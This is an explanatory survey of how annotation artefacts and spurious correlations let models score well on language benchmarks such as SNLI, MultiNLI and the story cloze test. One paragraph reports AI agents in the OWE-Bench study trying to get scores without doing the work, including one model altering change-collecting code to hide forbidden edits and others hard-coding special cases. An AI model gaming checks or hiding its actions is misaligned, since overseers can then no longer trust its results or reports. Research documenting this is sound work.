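# Spurious correlations and annotation artefacts in language benchmarks

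## What a benchmark score is meant to show, and how a shortcut breaks it

A language benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare what language models can do. In many benchmarks, the people or programs that wrote the questions accidentally left patterns in the wording that hint at the answers. A model that picks up these patterns can score well without the skill the benchmark was meant to measure.

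*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs. One of its items illustrates the problem. A crowd worker read a photo caption, the premise: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The worker then wrote three new sentences, the hypotheses. Given the caption, "There are at least three people on a loading dock" must be true, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" might be true, and "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is false. A model sees the premise with one hypothesis at a time and has to label the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction.

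A reader could guess all three labels without seeing the premise. The word "not" suggests a contradiction. The sentence about the woman's family looks neutral because a photo caption would hardly ever settle why she sells sticks. "At least three people" suggests entailment because it is the kind of vague wording people use when they turn a caption into something safely true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), who printed this item in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that a simple classifier with no access to the premises labels about 67% of SNLI correctly, while guessing would get about a third.

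### Why a random split rewards the clues

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, reduces a benchmark to three steps: splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting model builders do whatever they like with the training set, and ranking the models on the test set. The results can have large consequences. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor scores on a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped bring on a long slump in AI funding.

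The split exists to catch one particular failure. A model can fit its training items by remembering them, and then its score on those items is no evidence about new ones. So the makers hold some items back, usually at random, and compute the average error on the held-back set $D_e$:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its correct label and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer. We want to know the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average penalty over everything the same source could produce. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which the measured error is a good estimate of the expected error: the test items were not used to build the model, they are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough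 of them.

A benchmark full of artefacts can meet all three. The guarantee covers new items from the same source, and the artefacts come from that source. SICK, an earlier inference dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs, shows how evenly a split can spread them. In *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) divided it at random into two halves while balancing the labels across them. Each half received 712 contradictions, and any clue that marks contradictions in one half is likely to mark them in the other.

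SNLI puts each caption in only one of its three parts (550,152 training pairs, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing), so a model gains nothing by remembering captions. But workers from the same pool of about 2,500 produced all three parts, following the same instructions. A model that learns in training that "not" goes with contradiction can therefore use the same pattern to score points on the test. A test on items from the same collection as the training items is called an in-distribution test.

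### Item formats

Where the clues sit depends on what an item looks like. Five formats matter most.

| Format | What the model gets | What it has to return |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference (NLI) | A premise and a hypothesis | Entailment, neutral or contradiction |
| Reading comprehension | A passage and a question about it | An answer, often a name or phrase from the passage |
| Fact verification | A claim, with evidence or a collection to search for it | Supported, refuted, or not enough evidence |
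| Multiple choice | A question and several options | The right option |
| Paired answers | A question with a true answer and a false one | A judgement of which answer is true |

MultiNLI is a broader successor to SNLI in the first format. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), it takes its premises from nine sources of written and spoken English instead of photo captions alone, but its makers collected the hypotheses in much the same way as SNLI's.

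In multiple choice, the wrong options are called distractors. The best-known multiple-choice benchmark is MMLU, a set of 14,042 questions across dozens of academic and professional subjects. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 18.5% used only multiple choice. The format is easy to score, though they also warn that models can game it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes TruthfulQA as a probe for common misconceptions. TruthfulQA supplies both true and false answers to its questions, so researchers can also use it in the paired format.

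### Fine-tuning and prompting

A model can come to a benchmark in two ways, and shortcuts get in differently in each.

In fine-tuning, developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on the benchmark's training items, adjusting its internal weights until it gives the right labels. The artefacts it learns come from those items. If comparing the two sentences and spotting the word "not" both lead to the correct label, "contradiction", training rewards them equally. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue more generally in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a network cannot infer from the training data which of several working solutions its designers intended.

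Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user puts the question into the model's input with instructions and perhaps a few solved examples, which is known as in-context learning. Unless SNLI was in its general training data, the model has had no chance to learn that benchmark's patterns. It may still copy a pattern in the solved examples. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research on this problem. The model may also use regularities it learned from ordinary text and other tests, such as how wrong options tend to be worded.

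The difference matters when reading older evidence. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), another survey, dealt mostly with fine-tuned models of under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and discussed prompting only briefly. Findings about those models do not necessarily apply to the much larger models that people now prompt.

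Hardt points out that models now train on huge scrapes of the web, so evaluators no longer know how well each model's training has prepared it for a given test. He suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them, which would even out the preparation. If the benchmark has artefacts, though, this would also expose every model to them extensively, which could make the models rely more on shortcuts.

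### Artefacts, spurious correlations and shortcuts

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions, including whether Hans could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. Pfungst worked out that people unknowingly tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when it came, and that Hans stopped tapping when they relaxed.

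The questioner's small movement corresponds to an annotation artefact, a pattern that comes from how people or programs wrote or labelled the items and that helps predict the answer. The match between the movement and the right number is a spurious correlation, a link between an input feature and the answer that holds in the data but is not what the task is about. Exact definitions vary. "Stop when the questioner relaxes" is a shortcut, a decision rule that uses the link. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats "Clever Hans behaviour" in machine learning as another name for the same thing.

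Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a model can learn by which items they work on. Some rules fit only the training items. Others also work on test items from the same source, and a few of those still work when the items change in ways that should not matter. A shortcut works on test items from the same source but fails once the items change. More testing on same-source items therefore does not expose it, just as more performances with the questioner in view would only have added to the apparent evidence that the horse Clever Hans could do sums.

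An artefact is a property of a dataset, and a model takes a shortcut when it relies on one. In SNLI, the word "not" predicts contradiction, so a model could use it as a shortcut, but showing that a particular model does so requires separate evidence.

### Other ways to get an undeserved score

A model may have seen the test items during training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* lists several ways this can happen: benchmark files in scraped web data, blog posts and solution write-ups that repeat the questions, training sets that resemble the benchmark, and deliberate inclusion of the benchmark. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched three large bodies of web text for 50-character stretches of test items. They found more than trivial overlap for 12 of 24 benchmarks, with the overlap reaching 40% of items in the reading comprehension set SQuAD.

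Training on benchmark questions can raise a model's score considerably. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% when trained instead on a slightly smaller set that included three copies of all six benchmarks.

New questions written by the same procedure as the old ones help distinguish memorisation from a shortcut. A model that memorised the old questions loses its advantage on the new ones. This seems to have happened with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Bean and colleagues report significant drops on new, similar questions and think contamination is the likely reason. A model that relies on an artefact keeps its advantage, because the new questions contain the same clue.

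Wrong labels are a different fault from artefacts. Four more people labelled each of 56,951 SNLI pairs. In 6.8% of these pairs, the majority label differed from the one chosen by the person who wrote the hypothesis, and another 2% had no majority. Such errors mostly lower the score of a model that reasons correctly, and they inflate a score only where the model has learned to repeat the mistake. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artefacts can exist even when every item is correct, because the problem is the skewed mix of items.

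A model can also tamper with the system that computes its score. This is mainly a concern with agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with access to files and commands. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, reports attempts to get a score without doing the work in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). One model tried to hide forbidden edits by altering the code that collected its changes. No tampering raised a score, because the grader ran from its own clean copy. Some of the 38 attempts left the grader alone and exploited gaps between the task and its checks, for example by hard-coding special cases for publicly known functions. These attempts are closer to shortcuts, since a model that uses a shortcut on SNLI changes nothing outside the item and answers the question it was given, but for a bad reason.

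### What researchers knew before 2018

The SNLI result had precedents. SICK's makers generated many of its sentences by applying fixed changes to image and video descriptions. They usually produced a contrasting sentence by negating the original, so "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" became "A sea turtle is not hunting for fish". Lai and Hockenmaier (2014), whose system came first in the entailment part of the SICK competition, reported in *Illinois-LH* how the system's individual features performed on the trial data.

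| Features | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether either sentence contains "not", "no" or "nobody" | 85.4% | 0.0% | 86.4% | 61.0% |
| Share of words in common | 82.9% | 63.8% | 0.0% | 65.0% |
| Words in common, plus antonyms | 83.6% | 82.6% | 0.0% | 71.0% |
| Full system | 86.5% | 83.3% | 77.0% | 84.2% |

The check for negative words caught more contradictions than the full system did, but it was useless for entailment. Its overall accuracy was only a little above the 56.7% that a system gets on the test set by always answering "neutral". The clues were strong for particular labels but did not solve the dataset by themselves. Marelli and colleagues called the approach "very brittle" and wanted later releases to control for it. They also noticed that one team had used the order of the items' ID numbers, which has nothing to do with sentence meaning,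 in an unofficial run.

Automatic construction caused a different problem in the CNN/Daily Mail reading comprehension dataset. Researchers at DeepMind built its training set of well over a million questions from news articles and their bullet-point summaries. A program blanked out one name in a bullet point and replaced all the names with numbered markers, and the model had to find the missing name in the article. For *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) read 100 of the CNN questions. In 54 of them, a single sentence of the article repeated or paraphrased the question, and another 19 gave partial clues. Only 2 required putting several sentences together. The remaining 25 were ambiguous, too hard for a person, or spoiled by errors in the program that tracked which words referred to whom.

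Their own neural network answered 70 of the 75 usable questions correctly, so a better model could improve only slightly. This is a milder shortcut than the one in SNLI's hypotheses because a model did need the article, but mostly it only had to find the matching sentence.

SNLI came out between these two studies. Bowman and colleagues knew that SICK's partly automatic construction had introduced spurious patterns, so for SNLI they had people write every sentence freely.

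### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with tests of intelligence and personality. They cannot measure these traits, which they call constructs, as directly as height, so they need reasons to think that a test score reflects the construct. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure.

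Freiesleben and Zezulka write the reasoning as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where $M(F)$ is the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $I$ is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and $A$ is the set of assumptions that connect them. For example, $M(F)$ could be a high score on SNLI and $I$ the conclusion that "this model can tell what follows from a sentence". $A$ must then include the assumption that a model cannot get most of the labels right without working out what follows from the premise. That assumption is false, because the classifier that was given no premises got most of the labels right. The score is still a good estimate of performance on more SNLI items, but it no longer supports the conclusion.

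One standard check is to compare tests with each other. Scores on tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and the agreement should be specific to that ability (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces this check to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. But artefacts can also make scores agree. SNLI and MultiNLI share a writing procedure, so a model that relies on the writers' habits could do well on both, and their agreement would be weak evidence that either measures inference.

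Hardt partly defends benchmarks on the grounds that, in image recognition, accuracies changed a good deal from one dataset to the next but the ranking of models stayed surprisingly stable. If language benchmarks behaved the same way, a shortcut would cast more doubt on the claim that a model gets 85% of inferences right than on the claim that it outperforms another model. That depends on both models using the shortcut to a similar degree, and Hardt says this stability does not extend to the many-task benchmarks used for large language models.

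Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. That figure includes articles with quite modest evidence, such as the use of realistic tasks, which can still contain clues that give away the answer.

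## How artefacts get into a dataset

Each way of producing benchmark items leaves its own kind of artefact.

### Writing hypotheses to order

Bowman and colleagues asked SNLI's workers to write one hypothesis for each label. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes the same procedure for MultiNLI.

A worker who writes hundreds of examples needs a method, and Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers settled on rules of thumb that let them write quickly. The words that best predict each label fit that explanation.

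| Label | Telling words in SNLI | Telling words in MultiNLI | Likely rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, animal, instrument, least | some, something, sometimes, various | Replace a detail with something vaguer |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | because, popular, many | Add a plausible detail or reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, cat | no, never, nothing | Deny the premise or describe a scene that rules it out |

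For entailment, "dog" becomes "animal" and "beach" becomes "outdoors". For a neutral sentence, the worker adds a mood or a purpose.

Workers writing contradictions for SNLI often described people as asleep. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, listed the ten most frequent words that strongly predict contradiction in the dataset, including "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps". Most of the captions describe somebody doing something that a sleeping person can't do, so a worker can write that the person is asleep without thinking hard about the caption. "Cat" is also a clue to contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

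Each of these words is fairly rare, and none of the five most telling words for any label appears in more than about 8% of that label's hypotheses. The classifier that correctly labels 67% of SNLI without the premises therefore has to combine many small clues, some of which are phrases. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) lists "a human" and "is outdoors" among the phrases that occur with entailment more than 80% of the time.

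The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. The same habits would explain this difference, since adding a purpose lengthens a sentence and dropping details shortens it. Some workers seem to have done little more than delete words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words that appear in it, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory hypotheses.

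MultiNLI has weaker artefacts of the same kind. The classifier that is given only hypotheses labels about 53% of it correctly, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label. Hypothesis length is less informative, which Gururangan and colleagues attribute to the wider range of text. Williams and colleagues report that 0.9% of MultiNLI's hypotheses differ from their premises only by deletion, compared with 2.5% in SNLI. So more varied premises helped, but workers still had to write one sentence for each label, and the artefacts remained.

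The MPE dataset, like SNLI, is built from photo captions. Its makers simplified captions of the same photo or a different one into hypotheses and had people label the resulting pairs afterwards, whereas SNLI's makers asked people to write a sentence for each label. Poliak and colleagues found that a classifier given only MPE's hypotheses did no better than always choosing the most common label (42.4%), while the same kind of classifier got 69% on SNLI against a baseline of 34%. This suggests that SNLI's clues come from people writing sentences to fit a label, not from the photo captions. The comparison is imperfect because MPE has only about 10,000 items, which gives a classifier far less to learn from.

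### Examples in the instructions

SNLI's instructions came with a worked example for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The sample answers were "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

The first answer calls the dogs "animals", drops their number and replaces the field with "outdoors". The second adds a purpose. The same habits later turned up across the dataset, and Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. But they had no comparison group, and people who had never seen the example might also have used "outdoors" for outdoor photos.

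In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect in 14 other benchmarks, most of them question-answering sets. For each one, they read the examples in the workers' instructions, identified the most common word pattern and searched the finished dataset for it. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the instruction examples and 60.5% of the items workers wrote, though the figures varied a good deal between benchmarks.

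| Benchmark | Pattern | Share of instruction examples | Share of test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (how long events last) | "How long did…" and variants | 100% | 87.6% |
| DROP (arithmetic on facts in a passage) | "How many yards…", "How many points…" and similar | 70% | 62.5% |
| Quoref (working out who a passage refers to) | "What is the name…" and variants | 36.4% | 60% |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | "Which is…" and variants | 42.9% | 20.7% |

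Annotators may repeat a phrasing because they saw it in the instructions' examples or because the task calls for it. Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. For event durations, "how long" appeared in 68% of the questions when the students saw examples and 38% when they didn't. For Quoref's task, "What is the name" appeared in 32% with examples and 8% without. The experiment was small and didn't use crowd workers, but the differences are large. "How long" was still common without examples, so the task itself probably explains some of the repetition.

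In SNLI, the word "nobody" points to a particular label, whereas a copied question pattern such as "How long did" only indicates that the answer is a duration. Copied question patterns mostly make a benchmark cover less than the skill it is named after, so a model can do well on Quoref by getting good at one kind of question.

The effect on scores depends on the training data. When Parmar and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on DROP questions with the common pattern, it had an F1 score of 75.7 on test questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the rest. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and wrong answers. After training on all of DROP, the model did slightly better on questions without the pattern (78.9) than on those with it (76.0). Across seven datasets, after training on the full datasets, the smaller models they tested averaged 56.4 with the pattern and 52.4 without it, and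 the gap was narrower for larger models. They conclude that the patterns inflate scores, which may be right, but a gap of this size could also arise if the questions without the pattern were harder.

### Writers a model can recognise

Workers also have their own writing habits, which matter most when a few people write most of a dataset. This is common because researchers like to keep their best workers. In OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark, one person wrote 24% of the questions.

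Suppose a question writer tends to make the right option more detailed than the distractors. A model that recognises the writer's style can use this clue, which may not work on other people's questions. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for this problem in OpenBookQA, MultiNLI and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They used BERT, a Google language model that researchers often fine-tuned for such tasks.

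Telling the model who had written each item raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. Accuracy also rose by 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could be chance (p = 0.12).

They then tested whether a model could identify the writer from the text. On CommonsenseQA, BERT identified the five most prolific writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 (1 is perfect). Its scores on MultiNLI were all below 0.5.

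The third experiment is the most relevant to benchmark scores. Geva and colleagues trained the model on examples from some writers, tested it on examples from others, and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for each of five groups of unseen writers. On the other two datasets, it fell in only about half the cases.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the unseen writers had simply written harder questions. They held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved between 10% and 30% of that person's questions into the training set while keeping the set's total size the same. If the questions were simply hard, a few examples shouldn't help much, but accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. The model had evidently learned something specific to the writer,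 though this could include favourite topics as well as style.

On MultiNLI the extra examples made almost no difference. MultiNLI has 380 writers and over 400,000 items, so no one person's habits dominate. It still has plenty of artefacts, so most of its clues must come from habits that many writers share. Putting different writers in the training and test sets would help with OpenBookQA but would probably leave most of MultiNLI's clues in place.

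### Story endings

The ROC story cloze test shows that artefacts can enter a dataset despite careful design. *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced the test to measure common sense about everyday events. A model reads four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. In one item, Karen goes to a concert with her new college roommate and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is "Karen became good friends with her roommate" and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate."

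Mostafazadeh and colleagues had the same worker write both endings for a story so that differences between writers couldn't reveal the answer. Each ending had to mention a character from the story and make sense when read alone. Three other people then rated every completed story, and only 3,742 of the 13,500 items were kept. Simple methods based on word overlap or sentiment scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best model reached 58.5%. Mostafazadeh and colleagues thought it "safe to say" that a model that did well showed some deeper understanding of stories.

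That turned out to be wrong. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a simple classifier on the endings alone, using sentence length, short runs of letters, and sequences of common words and parts of speech. It chose the right ending 72.4% of the time, only 2.3 points below the best system of the time. The earlier simple methods had missed this because none of them learned from labelled examples what wrong endings tend to look like.

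The workers had written right and wrong endings differently. Wrong endings more often began with a name, ended with a noun and used negative words such as "hates". Right endings had more adjectives and more uses of "and". They were also slightly longer, at 8.75 words on average against 8.47.

Schwartz and colleagues also compared right endings with the original final sentences, which people had written as part of their own stories. Both kinds are coherent, so a classifier can't use coherence to tell them apart. It still classified 68.5% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Original endings were longer, at 11 words on average, and had more exclamation marks. Even finishing someone else's story seems to change how people write. Schwartz and colleagues suspect that each task puts writers in a different frame of mind, but they didn't test this explanation. They note that wrong endings share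 some features with deceptive writing.

Clearer instructions to writers may reduce artefacts. COPA, an earlier test of common sense, also asks a model to choose between two sentences, but its makers told writers to be brief and to avoid names and slang. The same style classifier got only 53.2% on it, but COPA has only 1,000 items, which may partly explain the low score.

The story cloze test later got a revised version, which *EventGround* (2024) describes as an attempt to correct the artefacts in the original. It partly succeeded. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) reports that a model given only the endings scored 80.6% on the original test and 69.1% on the revised one.

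Artefacts can enter any benchmark whose right and wrong answers come from different processes. SWAG and HellaSwag, two sentence-completion tests, have machine-written wrong endings. In HaluEval, a test for hallucinations, the true and false answers differ in length.

### Edits made by a program

Sentences generated by a program can also contain artefacts. In FN+, another inference dataset, a program replaced a single word in each sentence. If the new word was a good paraphrase, the pair was labelled as entailment. If people had judged that the word was not a paraphrase, the pair got the other label. "That is the way the system works" could become "That is the way the framework works" or "That is the way the system creations", which is ungrammatical and could give away the label.

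The last sentence is ungrammatical, which is a clue to its label. Poliak and colleagues found few words in FN+ that gave away the label, yet their classifier still beat the baseline by about 4 points without seeing the premises. They then read 200 of the edited sentences. Of those the classifier had correctly marked as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those it had correctly marked as not entailed. A model could therefore improve its score on a test of meaning by detecting bad grammar.

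### Language models as writers

Language models can now do crowd workers' tasks quickly and cheaply, and some workers may already be using them unofficially. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers on one summarisation task used a language model to write their summaries.

The same two researchers had already tested whether hypotheses written by models contain the same kinds of clues as those written by people. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), they gave four models nearly the same instructions as SNLI's workers, including the example about the two dogs. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions, producing 133,629 training pairs per model. They checked 300 pairs from each model by hand and dropped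 Google's PaLM 2 because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

They then trained two classifiers, Naive Bayes and BERT, on the hypotheses alone. Naive Bayes is a simple method based on which words appear in a sentence, while BERT can also use their order and context.

| Who wrote the hypotheses | Labels the researchers agreed with | Naive Bayes accuracy, no premise | BERT accuracy, no premise |
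|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's crowd workers | 92.7% | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 89.7% | 85% | 91% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 83.7% | 80% | 86% |

All three models produced hypotheses that were much easier to label without the premise than human-written ones. GPT-4 had the most accurate labels and the most predictable hypotheses, so checking its items one at a time would not have exposed the problem.

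The main reason seems to be repetition. Given a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool" as its contradiction. The answer is valid, but "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. SNLI's makers had caught a few workers reusing the same sentence and warned them against it, but about 2,500 people will still come up with a wider range of ideas than one model answering the same request tens of thousands of times.

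The later paper measured how concentrated the clues were. A naive Bayes classifier using only ten words got more than 60% of the labels right on every model-written dataset. On SNLI, a ten-word classifier barely beat always giving the most common label.

The models also seem to have copied from the worked example. "Couch" and "sitting", which come from the sample contradiction, were strong signs of contradiction in Mistral's data. In Llama 2's data, 95% of the uses of "catch" were in neutral hypotheses, as in the sample. People may have done something similar when writing SNLI, where 81% of the uses of "couch" are in contradictions.

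Some artefacts in model-written hypotheses match those in crowd-written ones. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on SNLI's. GPT-4's training data may have included SNLI, which could be one source of these artefacts. But GPT-4 didn't simply copy the dataset, because its hypotheses shared few words with those people had written for the same captions and labels.

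Proebsting and Poliak deliberately studied raw output from language models, but most people who build datasets this way filter it. The models they used also date from 2023, and newer models may produce less repetitive text.

*SEA-NLI* (2026) uses a weaker check on its inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. It prompts two versions of Google's Gemma 3 model without the premises, rather than fine-tuning them on the dataset. The models got F1 scores of only 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, and the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. But a low score doesn't establish this, because a model that answered "neutral" whenever the premise was missing would get an average F1 of about 17% on a balanced set, however many clues the hypotheses contained. Training a classifier on the hypotheses, as Proebsting and Poliak did, would be a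 much better test.

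## When a correlation counts as spurious

In SNLI, the words "cat" and "not" in a hypothesis both correlate with the contradiction label. In film reviews, "amazing" correlates with a favourable verdict. Word counts alone don't distinguish these three correlations, but they seem to deserve different treatment. Cats have no special link to contradiction, "not" has some link to it, and "amazing" is a word of praise. Researchers define "spurious" in several ways, and which of these correlations count as spurious depends on the definition.

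In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to find out why researchers objected to the correlations they called spurious. The most common objection, in 44% of the papers, was that a correlation would fail on new data. Others were that the feature was irrelevant to the task (36%), that relying on it could do harm (28%), and that a person wouldn't use it (18%). A paper could give several reasons. Only 4% used the standard statistical definition, a correlation with no causal link. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still describes the field as lacking a unified formal definition.

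The most common objection to a correlation is that it won't generalise, but anyone who raises this objection has to name the new data they have in mind. As Bell and Wang point out, no rule works on every possible collection of data. Treating "amazing" as a sign of a positive review, for example, would fail on a collection of sarcastic reviews.

### Every single-word correlation

The strictest definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. Let $x_i$ be a simple yes-or-no feature of an item, such as whether it contains a particular word, and let $y$ be the label. They call a task a competency problem if no such feature gives any information about the label on its own:

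$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{\text{number of labels}} \quad \text{for every feature } x_i$$

In a competency problem with positive and negative film reviews, half the reviews containing "amazing" would be negative. In NLI, a third of the items containing "cat" would be contradictions. Gardner and colleagues argue that all complex language-understanding tasks are competency problems, and that every correlation between a single word and a label is therefore spurious.

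Their reason is that people understand language by combining words. "Amazing" can appear after "not", in a sarcastic remark, or in a complaint that it's amazing anyone paid for a ticket, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. A model that does has learned reviewers' habit of using the word in praise. Gardner and colleagues admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, and they mostly use single words.

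The claim is easier to accept for NLI than for film reviews. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, adopt it only for NLI and for deciding whether two questions are duplicates. Both tasks are about how two texts relate, so the word "nobody" in a pair shouldn't reveal whether one sentence follows from the other. Yet in SNLI's training data, 2,368 pairs with "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not.

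### How a small preference becomes a lasting artefact

Gardner and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model of how people's habits turn a competency problem into a dataset full of artefacts. Suppose half of the possible items containing "amazing" are positive and half are negative. The writer thinks of items one at a time. Whenever an item pairs "amazing" with the negative label, the writer rejects it with probability $r$ and thinks of another.

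Out of 200 candidate items containing the word, all 100 positive ones survive, along with $100(1-r)$ of the negative ones. The share of positive items among the survivors is therefore

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{100}{100 + 100(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

The replacements for rejected items don't change this share, because the writer filters them in the same way. The share is $1/1.8$, or 0.556, if the writer rejects one in five of the unwanted pairings ($r = 0.2$), and $1/1.5$, or 0.667, if the writer rejects half of them ($r = 0.5$). Writers would have to reject more than 99% of the unwanted pairings to produce a word as lopsided as "nobody" in SNLI.

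The number of items doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the expected share, but it does reduce the random variation around it. With $r = 0.2$ and 100 items containing the word, the standard deviation of the observed share is about 5 percentage points, so a share of 55.6% could easily be chance. With 10,000 items, the standard deviation is about half a point, and the same share is very unlikely to be chance. A larger dataset therefore makes weak artefacts easier for researchers to detect (Gardner and colleagues build a statistical test on this) and easier for a model to pick up in training.

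Adding more writers can help, because one person's preferences may cancel another's. But it won't remove preferences that most writers share, which caused most of MultiNLI's artefacts.

Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model roughly reproduces the outcome, not that people really write this way. A more serious limit is that the derivation starts from an even split, so it shows how data can depart from a competency problem but not that judging film reviews was ever one. Real reviewers probably never used "amazing" as often in bad reviews as in good ones.

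### Pizza, sushi and "wasn't"

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, takes up this point with a toy grammar, a set of rules that generates tiny restaurant reviews at random. Each review names a food, then has a verb phrase and a description, as in "The pizza turned out to be crispy and delicious." The grammar first chooses a food and a sentiment together, with these probabilities:

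| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | $(1-\alpha)/4$ |
| Sushi | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | $(1+\alpha)/4$ |

If $\alpha$ is 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative, so the word "pizza" predicts a positive review well. Yet changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a review leaves it just as positive. The feature correlates with the label even though changing it never changes the label.

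The reverse can happen with the rest of the sentence. For a positive opinion, the grammar generates "was delicious" with probability $\beta_+$ and "wasn't disappointing" otherwise. For a negative opinion, it generates "was disappointing" with probability $\beta_-$ and "wasn't delicious" otherwise. If both probabilities are one half and positive and negative opinions are equally common, the four phrases are equally common. "Delicious" and "wasn't" then each appear in as many negative reviews as positive ones, so neither word alone predicts the sentiment, although changing either one reverses the meaning.

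Eisenstein's two properties are informativeness, meaning that the feature predicts the label in the data, and invariance, meaning that changing the feature does not change the label. His examples show that knowing whether a feature has one property does not tell you whether it has the other.

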